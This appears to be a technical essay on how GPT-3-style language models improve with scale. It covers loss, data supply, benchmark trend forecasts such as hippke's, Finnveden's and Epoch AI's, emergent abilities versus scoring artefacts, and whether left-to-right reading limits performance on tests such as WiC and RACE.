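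The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best-known case in which a modest fall in loss came with a striking gain in ability. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter, measured on slightly different test texts. This correction helps his argument, since learning from examples in the prompt came with a smaller drop than he supposed. It doesn't make the next drop any easier to interpret. Gwern wrote that he did not know what a further 30% reduction would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

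He did argue that human-level loss would be enough, because a model that predicted every text as well as a person does could do any job that consists of writing. This argument requires human-level prediction on every text, and a model can reach the human average without that. By a rough conversion at 4.3 characters per token, the 2.00 nats that the Chinchilla formula gives for GPT-3 comes to 0.67 bits per character, already about as good as Gwern's human figure of 0.7. Yet GPT-3 still had trouble with whether cheese melts in a fridge. It could also recite names, dates and quotations that few people remember, and strengths like these can offset such failures in the average.

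No value of the average loss marks the point at which a model becomes an oracle. Researchers can fit a curve relating benchmark scores to loss, but they have to measure the scores first.

### The supply of text

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws already implied that data would limit how far the loss could fall. Their recipe for efficient training increased the number of tokens by only a factor of 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. Their data law predicts that this much extra text lowers the loss by 5% to 6%, while their compute law predicts a drop of 11%. If both trends continued, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data allowed.

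"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its scaling laws for compute and data would contradict each other at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It conjectured that a transformer at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of that estimate, and in 2020 some readers concluded that further scaling would bring little improvement and that text was now scarcer than compute. Others replied that GPT-3 showed no sign of departing from the trend, and that a context longer than the 1,024 tokens used in the experiments might move the limit further out.

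Kaplan and colleagues warned that the point where their scaling laws conflict could be ten times higher or lower than they estimated. With the rounded constants printed in their paper, it falls nearer to 10⁵ petaflop/s-days. Much of the conflict came from their recipe for dividing compute between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues later found used too little data. Readers who thought GPT-3 had too little text were right, but the remedy was to train on more.

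The practical difficulty is the amount of data needed. The largest run in the table needs 200 trillion tokens, and one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for a model of that size is 292 trillion. MassiveText, which includes web pages, books, news and program code, contains about 2.4 trillion tokens in total, based on the sampling shares that Hoffmann and colleagues report. Meta trained Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, on up to 9 trillion tokens in several languages. For a model with ten trillion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.80. A data set as large as those developers have already assembled would therefore achieve nearly three-quarters of the 0.21 nats that more data could save in the table. Achieving the rest would take 22 times as much text, and less text is available once it has been filtered for quality.

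Developers can also train on the same text several times, as OpenAI and DeepMind both did with Wikipedia. But D in the Chinchilla formula counts tokens seen once, and Hoffmann and colleagues extend their results to other data sets only for training of no more than one pass. A second pass can teach a model something it missed on the first. After many passes, the model can start to memorise the wording, and then its loss keeps falling on that text but not on new text. Repetition therefore helps when text is limited, but a model learns less from reading 2 trillion tokens a hundred times than from reading 200 trillion different ones.

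Synthetic text, which a model writes for another model to learn from, has no such limit on quantity, but the split between entropy and divergence implies a limit on quality. The best possible predictor of a model's output assigns the same probabilities as that model, errors included, so a student trained only on such text can at best become as good as its teacher. Learning from a better model is still useful for small models, and Meta used the predictions of two larger models in training the smallest Llama 3.2, but the largest model has no better teacher to learn from.

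This changes if something other than the teacher selects the text. A program that checks proofs can discard the wrong ones, leaving proofs that are better than the teacher's average, so the student learns from the checker as well as from the teacher. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and is much harder in history or medicine, where somebody has to find out whether a statement is true. It also stretches the definition of GPT-3-style scaling, because although the student still only predicts the next token, choosing its text by whether the answers are correct adds much of what reinforcement learning on checkable problems would.

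## What benchmark scores do as models grow

Loss measures how well a model predicts text on average, but a user wants to know which questions the model gets right. hippke therefore used GPT-3's benchmark scores, and tried to estimate from the shape of each curve how much the score would rise in a larger model.

### Sorting the tests by the shape of their curves

*Predictions for GPT-N* uses results on 63 tests, counting variants separately, from an appendix to the GPT-3 paper. The appendix covers all eight model sizes, with zero, one or many examples in the prompt. For a few tests, hippke used a statistical method called Bayesian model selection to decide whether a straight line or a curve explained the points better, and judged the rest by eye. hippke warns against extending the trends far beyond these eight sizes.

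hippke sorted the tests as follows. "Straight" refers to a graph on which each tenfold increase in size takes up the same width.

- Flattening: HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions), LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), PIQA (everyday physics), OpenBookQA (science questions), the reading tests CoQA, QuAC, RACE and ReCoRD, the sentence-comparison tests CB and WiC, and, less clearly, translation.
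- Straight: the trivia tests TriviaQA and WebQuestions, ARC (school science exams), some reading and pronoun tests, the average of SuperGLUE (a standard suite of language-understanding tests), and restoring words whose letters have moved round in a cycle.
- Faster than straight: arithmetic, anagrams, removing stray symbols from a word, and restoring words spelled backwards.
- Stepped: ANLI and RTE, which both ask whether one statement follows from another.
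- Undecided between flattening and straight: seven tests, including Winogrande (working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to), DROP (reading with some arithmetic) and the analogies from an American college entrance exam.

A score can rise quickly as models grow and still be close to zero. Restoring words spelled backwards is in the fast-growing group of tasks, but the largest model got only 0.44% of them right with many examples in the prompt, and OpenAI concluded that none of its models could do the task.

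The shape can also depend on the prompt. The table gives the gain in percentage points for each of three increases in model size, the first two about tenfold and the last about thirteenfold.

| Test and prompt | 125 million to 1.3 billion | 1.3 to 13 billion | 13 to 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, many examples | 21.4 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| TriviaQA, many examples | 25.1 | 25.4 | 13.7 |
| TriviaQA, no example | 15.6 | 22.1 | 22.5 |

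As hippke found, gains on HellaSwag shrink throughout as models grow. TriviaQA scores keep rising steadily when the prompt contains no example, but with many examples the last gain is only about half the one before. A reader who saw only the many-example row might conclude that TriviaQA is flattening too.

Part of the slowdown may come from OpenAI training each of the eight models on the same amount of data, 300 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* describes this as more than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, which makes the curve through all eight flatter than it would be if the data had grown with the model. hippke's curves show the effect of increasing parameters alone, whereas GPT-3-style scaling can increase the data too.

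### Four reasons for a plateau

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every accuracy curve must eventually flatten, including those that have been straight so far. The commenter who raised bidirectionality pointed out this limit and added that GPT-3 was already near the top on LAMBADA, ReCoRD and CoQA. With many examples in its prompt, it scored 86.4% on LAMBADA and about 90% on ReCoRD. On CoQA it scored 85 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, within about three points of people.

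Steady progress can look like a slowdown on a graph of accuracy. Suppose a model starts with even odds of answering correctly, and each tenfold increase in size triples those odds. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1, 27:1 and 81:1, so accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about two, although each step removes roughly half to two-thirds of the remaining errors. The last step barely shows on the graph, but it cuts mistakes from 36 per thousand questions to 12, which matters a lot for an oracle.

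The cap explains only part of the slowdown on HellaSwag. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly, corrected for guessing among the four options, rose by a factor of 5.2 with the first increase in size, 2.4 with the second and 1.6 with the third. These gains may have shrunk because the amount of training text stayed the same.

A plateau below 100% can also come from errors in the answer key. If 6% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 94%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the key's mistakes. A defensible answer can also be marked wrong when a question has two and the key lists only one. Annotators often disagree about whether one sentence implies another, so even careful people score well below 100% on tests of this. Matching the human score may then mean only that the test can no longer distinguish a good answer from a plausible one.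 Such noise probably does not explain GPT-3's 79.3% on HellaSwag, because people score 95.6%.

The way a model is prompted sometimes limits its score. In the LAMBADA benchmark, the missing word is always the last in its sentence, but an ordinary prompt doesn't indicate this. GPT-3 therefore gave some probability to words that could continue the sentence without ending it, and scored 76.2%. When OpenAI presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, preceded by several solved examples, the same model scored 86.4%. The new format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so benefiting from a better prompt may require a larger model.

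OpenBookQA probably has a ceiling of this kind too. GPT-3 reached 65.4%, while the best fine-tuned system at the time reached 87.2%. Higher scores were possible, so the gap must come from GPT-3's training, its design or the few-shot method.

Finally, a curve may be flat because the model is still too small. A commenter on hippke's post suggested that the flattening tasks might turn out like arithmetic, which seemed to need a qualitative breakthrough that came only at a certain size. If so, scores on those tasks could start rising again without warning.

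Each of these explanations needs a different test. Experts can check a sample of the questions for errors in the answer key. Researchers can look for a ceiling in the method by changing the prompt or fine-tuning the same network, as OpenAI's comparisons partly do. To find out whether a threshold lies ahead, they have to train a larger model, unless a finer measure already shows progress below it.

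### Arithmetic and sudden abilities

OpenAI tested its models on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time, and every other kind less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only 25% to 26% on four-digit problems and 9% to 10% on five-digit ones.

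GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems and found 17. It also searched for 2,000 subtraction problems and found two. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

hippke denied that arithmetic had improved in a step, and blamed OpenAI's graph for giving that impression. OpenAI trained nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth but steep rise in that range would look much the same as a jump.

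Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) generalized from such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic, in which the score stays near zero or chance over several model sizes and then climbs steeply. If they are right, a low and flat curve is poor evidence about what a larger model could do.

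Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five are right.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
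| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

On arithmetic problems with five-digit answers, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit still gets two problems in three wrong. Improving from 80% to 99% then makes it almost always right. A researcher who counted only fully correct answers would therefore see a sudden ability, even though accuracy per digit had risen gradually.

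When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one, the jumps mostly became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the jumps reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise.

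This convincingly explains why the curves look abrupt, but it doesn't make exact match a bad measure. A user who needs a five-digit total gains nothing from four correct digits if the other is wrong. Small error rates matter even more in long answers. If an argument has 50 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole argument is right about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 95% of the time. A gain in accuracy that hardly shows on a test of single steps could therefore make a large difference to an oracle.

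The length of the answer doesn't explain all of GPT-3's failures either. If its errors on each digit were independent, its 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition would imply about 93% per digit, and so 69% on five-digit answers. GPT-3 got 9% to 10% on five-digit problems, so either each digit must have become harder as the numbers grew longer, or errors must have spread from one digit to the next. Predictions for long sums based on per-digit accuracy on short ones would therefore have been far too optimistic.

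Finnveden thinks arithmetic and unscrambling, where scores jumped, are narrow tasks that a model can solve systematically once it has found the trick. He therefore considers sudden progress more likely on such tasks than on a broad range of tasks at once. An oracle would need that broad range, across which scores had so far moved together fairly steadily.

### Extrapolating from the loss

For his own forecast, Finnveden plots the eight models' few-shot scores against the logarithm of their loss, taken from the GPT-3 paper, instead of against their size. He then uses a scaling law to estimate the parameters, data and compute needed for a lower loss. Using loss avoids penalising the largest model for being trained on too little text, but it assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained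 on less.

Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on a test with two options and 25% on one with four. Finnveden rescales each score so that guessing counts as zero and the best possible performance as 100%:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) / (maximum score − score from guessing)

A model that gets 70% on a four-option test has a normalised score of 60% if the maximum is 100%. Where OpenAI reported human performance, Finnveden assumed the maximum was about five percentage points above it. He had no good data for translation, so he guessed.

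He then averages the scores within each of eleven categories and weights the categories equally. Improvement in OpenAI's average over all the tests had accelerated sharply at the largest model size. Much of that acceleration came from arithmetic, which had ten tests, compared with about four and a half in the average category. With equal weights, the acceleration was much weaker. Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored roughly as expected from the smaller models' results.

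To extend the curves, Finnveden fits both straight lines and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The normalised score in the sigmoid version is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·x))

where x increases as the logarithm of the loss falls, and a and b are fitted constants. Equal steps in x multiply the odds of success by the same factor, as in the example with the tripling odds. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, and the sigmoids to be somewhat too pessimistic, since the existing points looked quite straight. He left arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI out of the straight-line fits for individual categories, and ANLI out of the sigmoids, because it had only just begun to rise.

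With Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, his average reached 90% at about 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 32,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. When he redrew the graph in 2023 with Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the figure fell to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. At the 2020 price he assumed, 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the first run would cost about 42 billion dollars and the second about 2 billion. Both graphs used the same test scores, so the twentyfold difference came from the scaling law. An error in predicting the loss can therefore matter more than the choice of curve for the scores.

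Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) checks the trend against PaLM, a larger model that Google announced in 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens of training data. PaLM's average score fell on the curve that he had fitted to GPT-3 alone. It scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, on the trend for common-sense questions and reading, and below the trend on passage completion, pronoun tests and factual questions. He put little weight on the average because weighting the benchmarks equally is arbitrary. He also noted that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the curve, so matching it might mean that scale alone had improved scores slightly less than he had predicted.

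In 2023 he added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had not published PaLM-2's size, so he relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which implied about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With one example per prompt, PaLM-2's average score was about on trend. For GPT-4 he used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than twenty tests in his average, so this check was much weaker. GPT-4 was on trend on average and on HellaSwag, above it on ARC, and below it on WinoGrande and DROP. He had again expected better methods and additional training to put the model above the trend.

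The forecast therefore held up reasonably well over a roughly sixtyfold increase in compute, though only on tests within ordinary human ability.

### How far ahead the forecasts work

Three later models are too few to give a typical prediction error. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) measured this error by back-testing: fitting a curve to the weaker models and comparing its predictions with the scores of stronger models already in the data. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude in compute. The tests were BIG-Bench, its hard subset, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

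Like Finnveden, Epoch first used a scaling law to put the models on a common scale and then fitted a sigmoid to the scores. Its predictions of overall scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of six percentage points, and the error grew as it forecast further ahead. The method also needed models that had already made some progress, because scores near chance did little to help predict a steep rise.

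Single tasks were much less predictable. Epoch AI could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, but its errors were far larger for a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring rules, since a small change in probabilities can turn a wrong choice into a right one. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of these jumps, so the smooth overall curve does not guarantee that any particular ability will appear when predicted.

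An average error of six points is small for planning research but large for someone who wants an oracle. If the forecast is 94%, a result six points lower means twice as many mistakes as expected, and a result six points higher means none. Epoch extrapolated that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level, which it put at 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave about a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than eight times as much compute.

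The sigmoid is also an assumption, and its shape is restrictive. The rate at which a model moves away from guessing fixes the rate at which it later approaches a perfect score. A broken neural scaling law drops this restriction by joining several power laws with smooth bends, or breaks. With one break, it predicts the error rate y at scale x as

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The constant a is the error that remains at unlimited scale, and d is the scale at which the curve bends. Well below d, the reducible part of the error falls with exponent c₀, and well above it with exponent c₀ + c₁. A small f makes the bend sharp. If c₀ is near zero and c₁ is large, the score hardly changes until the model reaches scale d and then improves quickly, as happens with arithmetic.

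This formula can describe many more curves than a sigmoid, but it has six constants to fit, and GPT-3's series has only eight points per test. With noisy scores, very different constants could fit those points equally well. A sharp break beyond the largest model has almost no effect on the scores of smaller models, so no fitting method could find it from those scores alone. Finnveden took the proposal to mean that a forecaster might do better to use only the scores above about 50%, because the early rise may reveal little about the final approach. For GPT-3, this would have left few points on many tests.

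By 2025, forecasters had to work with models whose developers no longer published their training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested six methods on 38 models and six tests in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two methods predicted scores directly, one from compute and one from release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then converted it into a test score. Elo is a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across several tests.

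| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The figures are typical errors, in percentage points, for the best models of each period, and they rest on few models. The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from the release date, then the score from PC-1. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that dates work well because they reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. A correct forecast from dates is therefore weak evidence for GPT-3-style scaling, which holds the algorithm fixed.

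A forecast from early 2025 used release dates and Elo to predict scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. It predicted 54% for January 2026 with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the higher prediction. That is a good result for a forecast made that early, but it concerns models with tools and training that GPT-3 did not have.

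### What became of the flattening tasks

hippke's sorting also made a prediction, which later models can test. PaLM is the better comparison for the strict recipe. Google trained it only to predict the next token, reading left to right, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, although it changed some details of the transformer and the mixture of text. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback after its next-token training, and on images as well as text. The scores below are those that OpenAI and Google reported. They come from prompts with several examples, except for PaLM's TriviaQA score, which comes from a prompt with one. CoQA's measure is overlap with reference answers, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

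| Test | hippke's trend | GPT-3 | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | flattening | 79.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 |
| LAMBADA | flattening | 86.4 | 89.7 | not reported |
| PIQA | flattening | 82.8 | 85.2 | not reported |
| OpenBookQA | flattening | 65.4 | 68.0 | not reported |
| CoQA | flattening | 85.0 | 81.5 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | straight | 71.2 | 81.4 | not reported |
| WebQuestions | straight | 41.5 | 43.5 | not reported |
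| ARC, harder questions | straight | 51.5 | 65.9 | 96.3 |

From GPT-3 to PaLM, hippke's predictions held up fairly well. Of the five tests hippke classed as flattening, four gained between two and five points and CoQA fell. Among the tests hippke expected to keep rising, TriviaQA gained 10 points and ARC gained 14, but WebQuestions gained only two.

GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of people on HellaSwag, the first test on hippke's list of benchmarks where scores were flattening. Scores had kept rising, though more slowly, and Finnveden's sigmoid, which allows for the cap at 100%, roughly predicted GPT-4's result. This shows that the flattening in 2020 was not due to a limit of the test or its answer key. It doesn't prove that a larger GPT-3 would have done as well, because GPT-4 had additional training. PaLM-2's results can't prove that either, because Google trained it on a mixture of objectives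 rather than on next-token prediction alone.

The small gains on PIQA and OpenBookQA are harder to interpret. PaLM used more compute than GPT-3, but its 68.0% on OpenBookQA was still 19 points below the best fine-tuned system of 2020. Further scaling could slowly close this gap, or the gap could reflect a limit on what examples in a prompt can elicit from the model.

WiC, RACE and QuAC are stronger evidence of such a ceiling. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, and it scored at least 30 points below the best fine-tuned systems on RACE and QuAC. Neither the cap at 100% nor errors in the answer keys can explain GPT-3's poor results, since those systems had scored far higher on the same questions.

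## Reading text in one direction

The GPT-3 paper suggests that the model may have scored poorly on WiC, RACE and QuAC because it reads text in one direction only. This might hurt it on tasks that involve filling in a blank, comparing two pieces of text, or rereading a long passage before giving a very short answer. hippke listed all three tests among those where scores were flattening. If this explanation is right, the design caused those plateaus, and a larger model of the same design might not do much better.

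### What the causal mask forbids

A reading exam usually consists of a passage, a question and four possible answers. Suppose a prompt starts with the question "Why did Mara sell her boat?" and then lists the options: she needed money, she disliked sailing, the boat leaked, or she was moving inland. The passage comes last and mentions that she had taken a job in the mountains. GPT-3 computes its vectors for "she was moving inland" before it reaches the passage, and the causal mask prevents it from revising them afterwards. If the passage comes first, those vectors can draw on the sentence about the job and record that the passage supports this option.

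Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, express this formally. The vectors for the options are

- f(question, options) if the passage comes last;
- f(passage, question, options) if the passage comes first.

When the passage comes last, the options' vectors contain no information about it beyond what can be inferred from the question and options. Making the model larger does not remove this restriction, because the mask alone causes it.

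The model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, however, where it can attend to both the options and the passage. It can also start comparing them earlier, because the passage comes after the options and its tokens can attend to them. While processing the sentence about the job in the mountains, the network could already encode that this sentence supports the last option. Ok and Lee's claim that the model must do all the comparing at the end, in a single step, using option vectors that ignore the passage, is therefore too strong. The mask rules out only one way of matching options to evidence, and only experiments can show how well models use the others.

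### Attention and prediction

*On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a language model that "bidirectional" can describe. Bidirectional attention lets all the tokens in a stretch of text draw on one another. Bidirectional context means that the model learns to predict a token from the text on both sides of it.

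GPT-type models have neither bidirectional attention nor bidirectional context, and BERT has both. A prefix language model has bidirectional attention over the first part of a document but predicts the rest from left to right. A model with a causal mask can have bidirectional context without bidirectional attention if a word is replaced with a blank and moved to the end of the text. The model then reads all of "The bank was ___ and muddy" before it predicts "steep".

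Earlier comparisons of these designs used different data and amounts of compute. Artetxe and colleagues trained 24 models under matched conditions. The models covered six designs and up to five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens from the same collection of English text. The table gives results for the four designs they trained at the largest size. "One-way with blanks" keeps the causal mask but is also trained to fill in blanks. "Mixed" adds bidirectional attention over the first part of the text, which varies in length.

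| Measure | GPT type | One-way with blanks | Mixed | BERT type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss (nats) | 2.44 | 2.49 | 2.55 | not applicable |
| Filling in a missing word (%) | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Six tests, no examples (%) | 69.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 | not tested |
| Six tests, fine-tuned (%) | 88.6 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 91.0 |

The GPT type was the best at predicting the next token, and its lead did not shrink as the models grew. The one-way design with blanks was about 0.05 nats behind at both the smallest and the largest size, while the mixed design's gap grew from 0.07 to 0.12 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 would need 57 times as many parameters to improve by about 0.05 nats.

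Part of the difference comes from how much each design learns from a given text. A GPT-type model predicts every token, while a BERT-type model predicts only the 15% or so that the experimenters have hidden. Artetxe and colleagues gave every design the same number of tokens to read, so those that hide words or read the first part of a text without predicting it had fewer predictions to learn from.

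They also found that reading the earlier part of a text in both directions helps very little in continuing it. The mixed models predicted the last fifth of each document, once with bidirectional attention over the first four-fifths and once without. At every model size, bidirectional attention lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

Filling in a blank seems to require bidirectionality by definition, but a GPT-type model can do it indirectly. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so it can score the sentence with each candidate word w in place:

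P(w | text on both sides) = P(left, w, right) / Σ P(left, w′, right)

where the sum runs over all candidates w′. If "steep" makes "and muddy" a likely continuation and "bankrupt" does not, "steep" gets the higher score. With 32 candidates to choose from, the GPT-type model was right 78.0% of the time, less than a point below the BERT-type model. But it needs a separate pass for each candidate, whereas a BERT-type model needs one pass in total. A small BERT-type model had supplied the shortlist, and without one, the GPT-type model would have had to try its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

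### The evidence behind the conjecture

The GPT-3 paper supports the conjecture by comparing GPT-3's few-shot scores with those of the best fine-tuned systems. The table covers WiC, RACE and QuAC and, for contrast, two other tests from hippke's flattening group on which GPT-3 did well. The QuAC and CoQA scores measure overlap with reference answers, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

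| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| RACE, high school | English exam questions on a passage | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC | a conversation about a passage | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| CoQA | a conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| ReCoRD | supplying a name missing from a news summary | 90.2 | 92.5 |

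Guessing gives 50% on WiC and 25% on RACE. OpenAI's researchers tried several wordings for WiC, and none worked well. They also named ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the smaller models scored about 33% on ANLI, the chance level, even with examples in the prompt. On the third and last round of questions, the largest model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system.

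WiC and ANLI fit the conjecture, since both require comparing two pieces of text. The reading tests fit it less well. CoQA and ReCoRD also send the reader back to a passage for a short answer, yet GPT-3 came close to the best systems on both. On QuAC, which requires a system to handle the structure of a dialogue and select exact stretches of the passage, GPT-3 scored 13 points below even an early baseline. GPT-3's unfamiliarity with that format could explain the low score at least as well as the causal mask does.

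### What larger and later models scored

WiC provides the clearest test of the conjecture. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al.) reports that GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it with one example in the prompt. Google's PaLM, which also reads only left to right, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters. A version with 62 billion parameters, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did much worse. OpenAI's researchers had proposed a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a remedy, but about eight times GPT-3's compute was enough to produce some ability without one.

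PaLM's success shows that a left-to-right model can learn from a prompt to compare two uses of a word, which rules out the strongest version of the conjecture. But the method was inefficient, since the far smaller BERT-Large had already reached 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning.

On RACE, left-to-right models much smaller than GPT-3 have since come close to the best systems of 2020. Ok and Lee tested Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba with about a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. With the passage first and no examples, it answered 87.7% of the high-school questions correctly, 41 points above GPT-3 and about two below the best fine-tuned system in the table.

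Qwen2.5-7B has the same causal mask as GPT-3, so the mask cannot be what kept GPT-3 at 46.8%. The newer model also learned from far more text, and adding text is part of GPT-3-style scaling. Two other changes may have contributed to its higher score. The questions have been public for years, so recent training data may include some of them, and developers now choose training text more carefully.

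The largest GPT-3 had started to improve on ANLI, which made a fixed barrier unlikely. Artetxe and colleagues provide more evidence from MNLI, an easier test of the same kind. When given no examples, the GPT-type models beat the BERT-type models at four of the five sizes. QuAC is the least informative of the four tests, because the effect of its unusual format is hard to separate from any effect of reading direction.

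### Fine-tuning as the hidden difference

Comparing GPT-3 with a fine-tuned bidirectional model changes two things at once: the direction of reading, and whether the model has trained on thousands of examples of the task. To separate them, researchers need all four combinations on the same test. The results that Artetxe's team reports for MNLI at 6.7 billion parameters provide exactly this:

| | GPT type | BERT type |
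|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.5 | 89.6 |

Fine-tuning adds 33 points to the GPT type and 36 to the BERT type, while switching between the two designs changes the score by about one point in either row. A researcher who compared only the prompted GPT type with the fine-tuned BERT type would find a 34-point gap and might attribute nearly all of it to the causal mask.

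Design had a larger effect on other fine-tuned tests, in the pattern OpenAI's researchers had predicted. The BERT type led by 6.5 points on RTE, a test much like ANLI, and by 5.1 on MRPC, which tests whether a model can recognize paraphrased sentences. It led by less than half a point on two single-sentence tests. Bidirectionality therefore helps a model compare sentences, at least after fine-tuning, but not nearly enough to explain the gaps of 27 points on WiC and 43 on RACE.

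Developers cannot simply remove the mask from a finished GPT-type model. When Artetxe and colleagues removed it for fine-tuning, the largest model's average score fell from 88.6% to 80.3%. A network has to learn during its original training how to use text on both sides of a word.

It was also unclear in 2020 whether a bidirectional model could learn from examples in a prompt. *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners* (Patel, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that it could. The researchers used mT5, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters that had learned to fill short gaps in text. When asked to fill a gap with a translation, it often produced only the beginning. So they kept just the first word of each attempt, added it to the prompt and asked again, until the model signalled that it had finished. In translation from English into Russian, this raised the model's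 score for overlap with reference translations from 1.9 to 20.1.

Across 182 pairs of languages, mT5 with two examples matched the average few-shot scores of GPT-3 and XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model. It did better on pairs that included a language with little available text, and slightly worse on the others. Patel and colleagues put mT5 at about half the size of the other two models, so the GPT-3 in this comparison must be one of the smaller versions, with roughly seven billion parameters. The models had also trained on different mixtures of languages. The experiment shows that learning from a prompt doesn't depend on reading left to right, but the differences in size and training data keep it from showing which direction is better for translation. As a bidirectional model, mT5 needs more computation here because it has to process the whole prompt again for every word it writes.

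### When the passage comes last

Ok and Lee measured the effect of the causal mask more directly, by reordering the prompt without changing its content. They gave four multiple-choice tests to 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, putting the passage either before the question and options or after them. The right-hand column gives the results when they put the passage after the question and options, then repeated the options.

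| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Passage last, options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 39.1 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| SciQ (science) | 94.2 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| RACE, middle school | 74.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| RACE, high school | 69.5 | 48.8 | 59.7 |
| Average | 69.3 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

Putting the passage last lowered the models' scores by 14.7 points on average. In that order, they did barely better than with no passage at all.

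The unfamiliar order does not seem to explain the models' poor results. If it did, models with further training on instructions, in which the passage usually comes first, should have shown a larger gap than the base models, but the gap was almost the same. Five worked examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Nor do the models seem to forget the options when a long passage follows them. When Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat the options, the models reproduced 94.7% of them exactly with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

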